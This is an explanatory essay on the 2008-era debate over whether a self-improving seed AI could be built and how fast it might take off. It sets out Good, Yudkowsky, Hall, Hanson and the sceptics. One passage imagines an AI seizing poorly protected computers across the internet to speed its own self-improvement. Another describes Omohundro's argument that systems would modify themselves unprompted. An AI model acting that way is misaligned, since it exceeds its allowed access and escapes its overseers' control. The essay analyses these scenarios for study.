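# Can a self-improving seed AI be built? The arguments of the 2008-era AGI debate

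## What a seed AI is, and who argued about it

A seed AI is a computer program that can improve its own design, use each improvement to find more, and so grow far beyond what its makers wrote. The first version, written by people, may be quite modest. Between about 2007 and 2011, researchers and writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to learn and solve problems across many fields, roughly as people do) argued over whether a seed AI was possible. Some thought the idea was a mistake. Others accepted it but disagreed about how clever the program would have to be at the start, or how far it would get ahead of everyone else. They argued mostly on mailing lists and blogs, and sometimes used the same words to mean different things.

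### The term

Eliezer Yudkowsky called himself "the person who invented the term" seed AI in a post to the Extropians mailing list on 24 November 1999, titled *Re: AI*. He was correcting another member, Rob Harris, who had just likened seed AI to the evolution of life. A seed AI, he wrote, understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of the available hardware or was clever enough to create nanotechnology. Nanotechnology seems to be a way past the hardware limit, though, since the AI could presumably use it to build itself better hardware.

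Harris answered that he had come across the phrase about eight months earlier on a philosophy list, and had taken it for a flashy name for artificial life. Yudkowsky replied that he had published it before then, and the list's archive confirms this. On 7 September 1998 he had announced a long design document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Its alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs", the earliest known use of the term. He credited Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, with provoking the document by challenging the assertion that human-level AI implies AI beyond the human level.

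Yudkowsky's early writing is less clear about how much the program must be able to do at the start. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described a seed AI as "initially dumber than human" and set 2010 as the target for finishing one. He called Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, the best existing example, though it was not a general intelligence. Three years later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, took a stricter view. He argued that seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, because the method "only begins to yield benefits" once the program has some intelligence to apply. A later wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, goes further and defines a seed AI as an AGI from the start, though one of minimal intelligence. The older, looser sense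 is better for following the dispute because it leaves open whether general intelligence must come first, which the wiki entry settles by definition.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

A seed AI is supposed to become more capable through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each gain also raises the system's ability to make the next one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) described this as a system that "gets better at getting better" in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

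Yudkowsky's 2002 paper explains how one self-improvement could lead to another. Suppose programmers write the routine an AI uses to search its memory, and the AI later rewrites it. Because the AI now helps design the routine, anything that makes the AI cleverer, whether the programmers' work or its own, may enable it to improve the routine again. Yudkowsky cautions that a second round of improvement does not guarantee a third, and that if the AI has rewritten only a few small parts of itself, the second-round gains will be small compared with what the programmers contribute.

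He distinguished two kinds of process by dividing each into an improver and the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the material gets better but the improver stays the same. For example, a spam filter adds to its stock of telltale words as its user marks messages as junk, but the procedure by which it learns from those messages never changes. One of Yudkowsky's own examples was human culture, which has grown at an accelerating rate because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, while the brains doing the work have stayed about the same.

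In strong self-improvement, the gains feed back into the improver. Everyday examples are hard to find, and Yudkowsky thought the full version had no analogue in any known process. A workshop comes fairly close if it uses its lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe, then uses the new lathe to make a better one still, but the machinist doesn't become any cleverer.

Human culture grew roughly exponentially, but the force driving it was powerful from the start and stayed constant. A seed AI would start with a weak improver that changes as it goes. Yudkowsky concluded that the analogy with culture doesn't guarantee that a seed AI would grow exponentially at first, or that its later growth would be no faster than exponential.

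Learning how to learn is hard to classify as weak or strong self-improvement. In February 2002 the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed three grades of self-modification on SL4, a mailing list for discussing the far future of technology. A human brain has fixed low-level learning machinery but can acquire better high-level methods. An imagined "uber-brain" could also add new neurotransmitters, and a third kind of brain could rebuild itself molecule by molecule. In his reply Yudkowsky counted the ordinary human brain as weakly self-improving and the other two as strongly so. By this strict standard, a student who picks up better study habits has improved only weakly, which is somewhat debatable, since the student learns faster afterwards. Yampolskiy nonetheless also classifies learning to learn as weak self-improvement.

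Yampolskiy also describes some systems that don't qualify as RSI. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to avoid detection modifies itself without improving. A system that acquires more memory chips gets faster without getting better at improving itself; to qualify, it would have to engineer a better kind of memory. Another example is a program that speeds up other programs and then optimizes its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The figures are illustrative, but the example shows that a program can improve its own code and still quickly run out of improvements.

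Yampolskiy adds that a true RSI system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. That is a stronger condition than "getting better at getting better" requires. A system might gain ten points of ability, then five, then two and a half, with each gain made possible by the one before, and never gain twenty points in total. Whether real systems would escape diminishing returns is an empirical question, so it seems wiser to leave that condition out of the definition.

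### Forerunners

The idea is much older than the name. Alan Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced his imitation game, estimated that sixty people writing code steadily for fifty years might program a machine to play the game well. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He acknowledged that a machine with changing rules sounds paradoxical, but answered that learning changes only more modest rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity", while the basic rules of operation stay fixed. In the later vocabulary, the child machine is a weak self-improver, because changes to its basic design would come from the experimenter, who tries one child machine after another and keeps the better ones.

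Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed self-improvement as one of seven aspects of the problem. The proposal was for the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. Its three sentences on self-improvement say that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that people had already proposed some schemes for this, and that the question could probably be studied in the abstract as well. The proposal describes self-improvement as something an intelligent machine does and does not suggest it as a way of building one.

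The notion of a threshold comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on automata at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures were published posthumously in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann began with two observations that seem to conflict. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, so one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. Yet living things have descended from far simpler ancestors. He proposed that the first pattern holds below a "critical size" and the second can occur above it. An automaton below that size can only build automata less complex than itself, while above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others of greater complexity and potential. He guessed that the critical size would be millions of elementary parts. He also warned that these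 ideas would stay vague until somebody defined complication properly, a difficulty that arguments about seed AI would also face sixty years later. Turing similarly compared minds to atomic piles and asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical", so that one idea fed to it would set off a train of others. He described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" and did not claim it as an argument.

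The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, supplied the argument. The writer Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's first statement of it to 1959. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better, educating it, teaching it "its own construction", and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then advance far faster than any science ever had. His guess for the date was 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it runs in four steps:

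1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The third step is fairly safe once the first is granted. If people managed to design the machine, and the machine is far better than people at design, it ought to be able to improve on their work. The fourth step needs a further assumption, because each new machine might be a smaller improvement than the last, so that the series approaches a limit. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers later made this assumption explicit: a rise in intelligence must bring a proportionate rise in the capacity to design the next generation.

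Good's argument also starts with a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, and it does not explain how to build one. Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to start below that level and improve itself until it got there. In that respect it was the bolder proposal, and it needed an argument Good had not given, that a less capable machine could improve itself that far.

### The debate around 2008

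According to Muehlhauser, many of these ideas first took shape on the Extropians list, which opened in 1991. By the mid-2000s, much of the discussion had moved to SL4 and a separate AGI list. The programmer Matt Mahoney objected on the AGI list that a program cannot produce something more complex than itself.

The field was also gaining its own books and conferences. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper came out in 2007 in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a volume that Goertzel and Pennachin edited. The first conference on AGI, AGI-08, met in Memphis in March 2008, followed by a workshop on the social, ethical and "futurological" implications of AGI. The organisers complained that earlier discussions of this kind had not always been well informed about the technical work, and hoped this one would be. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, spoke there on "Engineering Utopia", Steve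 Omohundro spoke on the drives that an advanced AI would tend to have, and Hugo de Garis spoke on the war he predicted over artificial intellects.

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special issue on the singularity, with contributions from both believers and sceptics. The word by then had several meanings. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion, but others used it for rapid technological change in general. One contributor was the economist Robin Hanson, who shared the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Yudkowsky. Late that year the two debated the subject there in a long series of posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools become so good that it can enter and dominate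 most industries, and asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening.

### Three questions, four positions

People in these exchanges often did not separate three questions: whether a seed AI can exist, what ability it must have at the start, and how fast it would grow. Good's paragraph goes from the first to the third in a single sentence.

The question of whether a seed AI can exist has two readings. In his 2007 paper *Self-improving AI*, Hall pointed out that if people can build a mind equal to their own, that mind could also build its equal, but it would not follow that either could improve without limit. Early proposals also differed widely on starting ability. Good's argument starts with a machine more capable than the best human minds, while Yudkowsky's 1999 plan started with one less capable than ordinary people. Someone can also accept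 that a seed AI is possible, even one that starts with modest ability, but expect its improvement to take decades. A "hard takeoff" is much faster, a rise from about human level to far above it within hours to months, too quick for people to steer. Possibility, starting ability and speed also call for different evidence. A mathematical proof might settle whether unlimited self-improvement is possible, but it would provide very little information about how many months the process takes.

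The four main positions differ chiefly in which of these questions they answer with a no, or with a "not yet".

- Yudkowsky held that a seed AI can be built, and that once it is good enough at designing AI a hard takeoff is likely.
- Critics who spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy" held that a machine able to improve itself without limit is a mistaken idea, an objection that Hall set out in order to answer it.
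- Others accepted self-improvement but held that a program needs general intelligence before it can usefully redesign itself, so that the seed cannot be a shortcut to AGI.
- Hanson and those who reasoned like him expected machines to improve, but thought that a single system working on itself would fall behind an economy full of specialists who trade their improvements with one another.

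## The case that a seed AI can be built and would take off

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued mainly that a seed AI is possible. In his posts during the 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that it would take off in weeks or hours, not years or decades. He had much better grounds for believing that a seed AI could be built than for believing it would take off that quickly.

### Whether one could be built

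The argument for possibility starts with biology. About 750 megabytes of DNA specify a creature that learns, reasons and has general intelligence. Perhaps some unknown barrier stops human designers from doing the same. If there is no such barrier, Yudkowsky thought, a seed AI is very probably achievable too:

1. People can build an AI and improve it until its general intelligence roughly equals their own.
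2. Improving it is a programming problem, which people will by then have solved.
3. An AI with roughly human general intelligence can learn to solve the programming problems that people solve.
4. Such an AI can therefore improve its own source code.

He called it "the height of biological chauvinism" to accept that people could do this work but insist that the AI they had built never could.

That argument seems right, but its conclusion is modest. The people in the second step are a team drawing on decades of other people's research, while the AI in the third step matches only one person. One more competent programmer doesn't transform a large project, although a thousand copies of one might. The fourth step also supports only some improvements, so Hall's caution about unlimited improvement applies too. If human-level AI is possible, an AI that improves itself a little almost certainly is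 as well, but it might never grow far beyond what its makers wrote.

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to begin before the AI reached human level. His example was the optimizing compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor and rearranges them to run faster. An expert can still beat it on a small piece of code, but the compiler is fast and doesn't get bored, so programmers leave most optimization to it. An AI might similarly overtake its programmers at other narrow programming tasks. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, and suggested giving the AI a built-in sense for code, like the sense people have for shapes and colours.

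He described the AI's growing share of the work in stages. At first it helps no more than an ordinary compiler. Later it can improve a handful of its own components, though the programmers still do nearly everything. Then it does a significant part of the work, but progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. After that the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. The AI then reaches what he called open-ended self-improvement. By the time it has used up every improvement it can see, it has become clever enough to see more, and it no longer needs the programmers.

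The term RSI is now used more broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to the whole range of cases, including those where people still do almost all the work. RSI in that sense is hardly controversial. The dispute with Yudkowsky is about whether the open-ended stage exists, and he admitted in 2002 that he had no idea where it began.

### What software can do that brains cannot

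People can think about their own thoughts, but they can't see their neurons or watch a memory form. A program can open its own source code like any other file. Yudkowsky expected an AI to use this access to inspect and adjust processes that people can't observe in themselves, such as directing attention or forming a concept.

It could also make changes that evolution can't. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter codons to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare codons to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would corrupt every gene that uses that codon unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. Evolution can't coordinate changes like that, so the inefficient code stays. A programmer would replace the old codon everywhere first and then reassign it.

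An AI's hardware could also grow much faster than the human brain did. By Yudkowsky's figures, the prefrontal cortex of human ancestors took about five million years to grow sixfold, relative to the size expected for a primate of their size. When he wrote, computing power was doubling every eighteen months, which gives a sixfold increase in 3.9 years. A project with a promising result could go faster still by raising money and renting hundreds of times as many machines. Chips are also faster than neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip carries out billions of sequential steps in that time. The ratio is around ten million, but it overstates the advantage, because a brain does an enormous number of things at once and an AI might have to use much of its speed to imitate that.

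A later summary by Anna Salamon, of the institute where Yudkowsky worked, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds copying to the list. Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, give four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI:

- Software can move to faster hardware, and so think faster.
- Once one AI exists, making another is a matter of copying it, so their number can grow to fill the available machines.
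- Developers can edit and test variants of an AI far more quickly than they could ever vary a brain.
- Once an AI is better at designing AI than the team that built it, each change it makes to itself "improves the thing that does the improving".

Only the last of these involves a seed AI. A thousand copies of a good programmer, running at ten times human speed, would accelerate research even if none of them changed its own design. This makes rapid progress more likely overall, since it could happen even if recursive self-improvement failed. But for the same reason, rapid progress in AI would not by itself show that Yudkowsky was right about seed AI. Salamon and Bostrom also require more than his possibility argument does, because their AI has to outperform a whole team.

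A seed AI's most important advantage is access to its own code, but this is also its least certain advantage, because an AI that can read its code may not understand it. Yudkowsky conceded that a young AI would understand only small, simple parts of itself and would need its programmers to supply clear measures of success. He was also picturing an AI whose main workings had been written by people. When developers train a neural network instead, most of its abilities end up in a vast collection of learned numbers. The network could read those numbers as easily as any other file and still understand little about what they do. It could get around this by improving the training procedure and producing a successor, but each attempt would require a training run, which is much slower than editing a line of code.

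### Why a program would improve itself

Steve Omohundro, whose company was trying to build a self-improving system, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in which he offered a reason to expect that a program able to rewrite itself would do so even if nobody told it to. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) begins with the observation that everything a system does uses up space, time, matter or energy, and that inconsistent preferences waste them. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving from one city to the next, wasting time and petrol.

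Evolution removes flaws like this only where they have reduced the number of offspring animals had. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in his car's bumper every day for a month, presumably because its ancestors had never encountered one. A system that understands its own workings could look for such flaws in advance and repair them. He argued that these repairs would make it more like the rational agent of economics textbooks, which always chooses the action with the best expected result for its goals. Such an agent benefits from doing the same work with fewer resources, because it can use what it saves to pursue its goals. So a chess program and a theorem prover would both have reason to make their own code more efficient, even if nobody had given either one the goal of self-improvement. He added that an explicit goal could override this tendency, but with a drawback.

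This is a plausible account of motive, at least for a system that can already plan and alter itself, but it provides no evidence that there are many improvements to find. Omohundro's second talk, *Self-Improving AI and the Future of Computing* (2007), given at Stanford the following month, even suggests a reason to stop. He pointed out that a program can usually run faster if it is allowed more space, until in the extreme case it becomes a huge table of ready-made answers. But each extra bit of space generally adds less speed than the one before. Working out how to improve also takes time, and at some point it is better to act than to keep thinking about how to act. A rational system would therefore improve itself only while the expected gain outweighed the time and space required, which might not be very long for a narrow, fixed task.

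Omohundro said that no full self-improving system existed yet, though he knew of at least five groups working on one. Such a system would need formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. His closest thing to a proof that one is possible was a 2002 theoretical result by Marcus Hutter. Hutter described a single algorithm that can tackle any well-defined problem and, on large enough cases, takes at most about five times as long as the fastest algorithm. It spends most of its time running the best method it has found and the rest searching for a proof that another method is better. Omohundro acknowledged that the result isn't practical, but it does show that a program can in principle find better methods without human help. The improvement is limited, because no search can find a method faster than the fastest algorithm for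 the problem.

### Evolution, culture and the compiler

Many of Yudkowsky's readers told him that humanity was already improving itself recursively, because people have long used better tools to make better tools. He disagreed, and in *Total Nano Domination* he doubted that even using computers to make better computers was a strong enough loop to sustain itself. A few days later, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he explained the difference by dividing the work behind any achievement into five levels. The levels behind a bridge, for example, are natural selection, which built the brain; the brain's own workings; the methods of science; the knowledge of gravity that those methods produced; and the job of designing the bridge.

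In humans, the higher levels influence the lower ones, with almost no influence in the other direction. Designing a better bridge doesn't improve the design of the engineer's brain. But when an AI designs a better way of storing memories and installs it in itself, the lowest level changes the highest. This difference is real but not obviously decisive, since feedback between the lower levels was enough to take people from stone tools to computers.

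Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes three ways progress can speed up without any such redesign. In a cascade, one development makes the next possible, as when farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. An insight can make a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did, but nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. A cycle is more regular, because the output of each round becomes the input of the next.

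Yudkowsky's example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. The reaction can't sustain itself if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would pass this point between its 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place and the control rods far enough out, *k* reached 1.0006 and the intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough at that rate for the intensity to rise about 16,000-fold. If *k* had been 0.9994, the intensity would have levelled off. Yudkowsky warned that an AI can't be exactly like a pile, because it must find a new improvement each time, but he thought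 one could still ask how many further improvements the average improvement leads to.

Yampolskiy's imagined program stopped improving after a few passes over its own code, and a compiler that optimizes itself may stop after one. Suppose a slow optimizing compiler compiles its own source code and produces a faster version of itself. When the faster version compiles the same source code, it produces an identical copy of itself, because the optimization changed the compiler's speed but not its output. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares this to buying a single bond that pays once and never reinvesting the money.

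He also considered a more favourable case, a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every possible optimization, so that a faster version would get through more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can then do 20% more optimizing, which brings the total gain to 24%, and the next pass brings it to 24.8%. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so *k* is 0.2 and the total never passes 25%. Eurisko also ran out of improvements, even though it could modify the rules by which it modified its rules.

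### Stall or run away

By this reasoning, an early seed AI left to itself would stop improving almost at once, so its programmers have to keep improving it. As it becomes more capable, each improvement leads to more further improvements, and once *k* passes 1 the AI can keep improving without their help. Yudkowsky concluded that a process that improves itself in this way "should either flatline or blow up". Steady progress at a familiar pace would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", with improvements becoming harder to find at just the rate the AI became better at finding them. He called this a narrow keyhole and thought such a coincidence very unlikely.

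Yudkowsky supported this with the evolution of the brain. Evolution applies a roughly constant pressure and searches blindly, yet it doesn't seem to have slowed down on the way to human intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, not a hundred times. If blind search met no diminishing returns up to the human level, he reasoned, design guided by intelligence should hardly meet them there either.

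This evidence has some problems. The human line is not a fair sample, because only a lineage in which the search went well could produce anyone to write about it. And even if brains were easy to improve up to the human level, they may be much harder to improve beyond it. Yudkowsky himself mentioned two possible loopholes, that the curves might all change just past the part we know about, or that intelligent design might meet diminishing returns where evolution had not.

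For the argument to predict a hard takeoff, four things have to be true:

- The AI's improvements make it better at improving itself, and not only faster or better at other tasks.
- Improvements don't become harder to find as quickly as the AI becomes better at finding them.
- Nothing outside the loop, such as the supply of chips or the time an experiment takes, sets the pace.
- Each round of improvement is short.

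The compiler fails the first of these. Yudkowsky argued for the second and said little about the last, on which the timing depends. A process with *k* above 1 will keep growing, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. His *Sustained Strong Recursion*, for example, describes an investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5% who reinvests 80% of the interest. Her money compounds without limit, but takes about seventeen years to double. Fermi's pile, another of his examples, was past the critical point, yet it grew slowly enough for the people in the room to watch the recorder, discuss it and shut the pile down.

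Yudkowsky reasonably replied that a bond's interest rate stays the same however rich the investor gets, whereas a seed AI would get better at improving itself. If each doubling took less time than the last, growth would soon become fast even if it started slowly. But that depends on improvements remaining easy enough to find, which is the point in dispute. Without that assumption, the argument shows that a self-improving AI might well run away, but gives no particular reason to expect it to do so in weeks.

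### Weeks or years

The post *Hard Takeoff* adds some reasons to expect a fast takeoff that don't depend on recursive self-improvement. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, but only humans build cities. Yudkowsky thought this hinted that general intelligence might appear rather suddenly once the last piece is in place. He called it only a light suggestion, because the several million years since the two lineages split are enough time for many separate changes to add up.

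Yudkowsky also considered a sudden gain in resources. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that has worked out how to improve itself but needs fifty years to carry out the changes. It then takes over poorly protected computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to get more computing power. With a thousand times as many machines, the changes would take about eighteen days if the work divided perfectly. But Yudkowsky suggested that a middling program might become only ten times faster with 10,000 times the hardware, in which case the changes would still take five years. The new machines could also push *k* above 1, since every later improvement would have more hardware to run on. The takeoff could still be either hard or fairly gradual, depending on how well the program uses extra machines.

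Yudkowsky also expected a mind smarter than ours to find shortcuts that we can't foresee, as the Victorians could not have foreseen nanotechnology. He may well be right, but shortcuts that nobody can describe are poor evidence for any particular timetable. In 2002 he wrote that he had "no idea how fast progress will occur" once self-improvement became open-ended. By 2008 he expected the takeoff to last weeks or hours, and he had mostly added the keyhole argument and the evidence from evolution to his case.

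The prediction is also hard to test by waiting. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky told Hanson that most AIs would not take off, and that a process applied to itself could stay stuck for a billion years if its output was flat or bounded. A program that stalls is no evidence against him, since he would say that it hadn't yet reached the threshold. A better test would be a system that does a large share of the work of improving itself, year after year, but speeds up only gradually, which by his reasoning should hardly ever happen.

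## The case that unlimited self-improvement is a fallacy, and Hall's answer

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to stall at first and then, past some threshold, to improve at a runaway pace. Many AI researchers thought it would always stall. They and their colleagues had spent decades building programs meant to keep learning, but every one had got stuck at a disappointingly low level. They called the hope of building one that wouldn't get stuck the "bootstrap fallacy".

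Hall's 2007 paper, based on a talk at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, is the fullest statement of both sides from the period. He accepted that the sceptics were right about many particular programs and that the experimental evidence so far supported their view, but he doubted that one could generalize from those programs to all possible ones.

### What "without limit" means

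Hall borrowed an idea from the theory of computation. Computer scientists call a machine universal if it has a small set of basic operations and enough memory to compute anything that any other computer can, though perhaps more slowly. Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability at which a program can go on improving itself without limit, and he called this universality too. He also asked whether people have reached it. Universality might be possible even if human intelligence falls slightly short.

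Faster hardware would let an AI learn sooner, but only what it could eventually have learned on slower hardware. Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on machines of the same cost would run a thousand times faster and could produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. This assumes that computing power doubles every year. If it doubles every eighteen months, the factor is about a hundred.

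A seed AI doesn't need universality. A program whose self-improvement had a limit far above the human level would still grow far beyond what its makers wrote. To rule out seed AI, the sceptics therefore have to show that the limit is low, which is harder than showing that a limit exists.

### The sceptics' three arguments

The simplest argument comes from animals. Crows, grey parrots, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and cats house-train their kittens, but each species has a clear limit on the ideas it can form. A chimpanzee will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long it works. People are animals too, and much of their learning follows a built-in schedule, as when children pick up language. By adulthood their understanding of the world is fairly fixed. No known mind, animal or human, has improved without limit, so anyone who believes in such a mind has to show how it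 might work, and according to the sceptics nobody had.

This is good evidence that ceilings are common, but weaker evidence that they are unavoidable. If learning does have a threshold, every creature below it would have a ceiling, which is what we see. People also can't redesign their brains, so their failure to improve without limit is little evidence about a mind that could redesign itself.

The argument from experience starts with the Dartmouth proposal, which included self-improvement in its list of topics. John McCarthy, who co-wrote it, proposed a program called the Advice Taker in 1958. It inspired a lot of work on logic and planning but never learned in the general way he wanted. Later researchers designed general architectures for human-like thinking, but none of those learned as people do either. Hall noticed that programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined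 area, while more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but they too stopped making progress.

The most obvious way for a program to extend itself is to write more code. Automatic programming was a strong subfield until about 1980 but had largely disappeared by the time Hall wrote. The computer scientist Lou Steinberg suggested to him that this was because a description of what a program should do can be much simpler than the program only if the reader fills in the gaps, which can require any amount of knowledge about the world.

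Fifty years of failure is a serious record, but by Hall's estimate, only the ten or so largest supercomputers of 2007 could have run a human-level AI. Almost all of these programs therefore ran on machines too small to support one, however good the design. Language models trained on huge amounts of text have also overcome Steinberg's obstacle, since they now write programs from short descriptions.

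The third argument, from inductive bias, is more abstract and doesn't depend on any program having failed. A learner has to generalize beyond the examples it has seen, and it can do that only by making assumptions about those it hasn't. Those assumptions are its inductive bias.

Suppose a forager wants to know which mushrooms are poisonous. He can check four yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red and whether the stem has a ring. That gives 16 kinds of mushroom, and 2^16, or 65,536, possible rules about which kinds are poisonous. If he has no bias, he treats all these rules as equally likely. After he has learned about ten kinds, 64 rules still fit what he has learned. For each of the six remaining kinds, 32 of those rules classify it as poisonous and 32 don't, so the ten kinds he has learned about don't help him predict whether it is poisonous.

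His sister assumes that a single feature determines whether a mushroom is poisonous. That leaves only eight rules, and three well-chosen mushrooms are enough to identify the right one. But if mushrooms are poisonous only when they are red and have a ring, she will never learn the rule, no matter how many she sees.

In general, faster learning requires a stronger bias, and a stronger bias limits what the learner can learn. It also makes the learner more likely to get stuck at a local maximum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though a better one exists. The sceptics concluded that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn, so a universal one is impossible.

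The mushroom example also shows a way around this. The sister could try the single-feature rules first, then pairs of features if those failed, and so on. She would learn simple rules quickly and could still learn any of the others, though for the most complicated ones she would have to see nearly every kind of mushroom. No learner can learn everything quickly, but it can learn some things quickly and still be able to learn the rest.

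### The sceptics in *IEEE Spectrum*

Sceptics outside the AGI field were often blunter. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editorial that opened IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 special issue, mostly attacked the hope of living forever as an uploaded mind. The issue also surveyed ten scientists and technologists, and *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008) includes extracts from their answers.

Jeff Hawkins gave the answer that bears most directly on seed AI. He had co-founded Palm, which made handheld computers, and then Numenta, which was developing a computer memory system based on the human neocortex. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. But he said that a singularity in which intelligent machines design other intelligent machines until they become extremely intelligent in a short time "will never happen", and that there would be "no runaway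 growth in intelligence".

One of his reasons was that intelligence is "largely defined by experience and training". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong page, quotes a longer version of his answer, in which he adds that machines, like people, will need training in particular fields, and that this takes time and deliberate attention.

This is a good reason to expect the first such machine to take a while. It is less convincing for the second, which could be a copy of the first, training included. Hawkins knew this. Montana State University's *The Future of Intelligence*, which summarizes a chapter of his book, lists ease of replication among the strengths of intelligent machines. The LessWrong page adds that many copies could gather experience in parallel and share it. But copying can't supply experience that no machine has had yet, and a thoroughly redesigned machine might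 be unable to use what the old one had learned. If so, each major redesign would require another round of training.

Hawkins also argued that a computer able to design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. In the fuller quotation in Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, he concludes that we would end up in the same place and "just get there a bit faster".

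Yudkowsky also expected limits, so the disagreement is over how high they are and how soon machines would reach them. Hawkins's analogy doesn't settle either question. Machines that reached the ceiling in ten years would still have taken off, even if people working alone would reach the same ceiling in a thousand years.

Most of the other answers didn't discuss self-improvement. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, and gave domed cities and jet-pack commuting as examples. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a sceptic but admitted he didn't know why. T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, thought that if singularities were real we would have seen one by now. The same argument would count against anything happening for the first time. A blog post also called *The Singularity* (2008) counted only three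 of the ten as expecting a singularity within 70 years.

Two longer articles in the issue were also sceptical. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation while people adopted the same technology, so the singularity would be "a period, not an event". Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected to extending past trends indefinitely, and argued that his grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen more important inventions than he had. His objection is reasonable against some forecasts, but whether a seed AI is possible doesn't depend on technology in general having sped up.

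### Hall's case for universality

On the other side, Hall began with Ray Solomonoff's mathematical model of a perfect learner. Given a string of symbols, it considers every program that could have produced the string and combines their predictions of what comes next. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Like the sister's method of trying simple rules first, this favors simple explanations, but it never rules out a complicated one. Solomonoff proved that the learner can find any regularity in any string.

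No computer can carry out this method in full. Hall explained that if one could, the method couldn't be complete, because somebody could then write a program that runs the predictor and outputs something other than its prediction. The predictor would always be wrong about the program's output, even though that output follows a definite rule. But Hall saw no barrier to building better and better approximations, and concluded that no theorem could limit learning machines to a fixed level.

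That seems right, but it is less encouraging than it sounds. The same trick works against any predictor that a computer can run, including a self-improving one, because the program and all its future revisions can be treated as a single program. Every real learner therefore has something it can't learn, though it may be something nobody would care about. Computing time is the more serious problem. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try, so a search that tries all the 40-bit programs in an hour would take about 120 years to try all the 60-bit ones. Such a learner would never reach a fixed limit, but its progress would slow until it seemed to stop.

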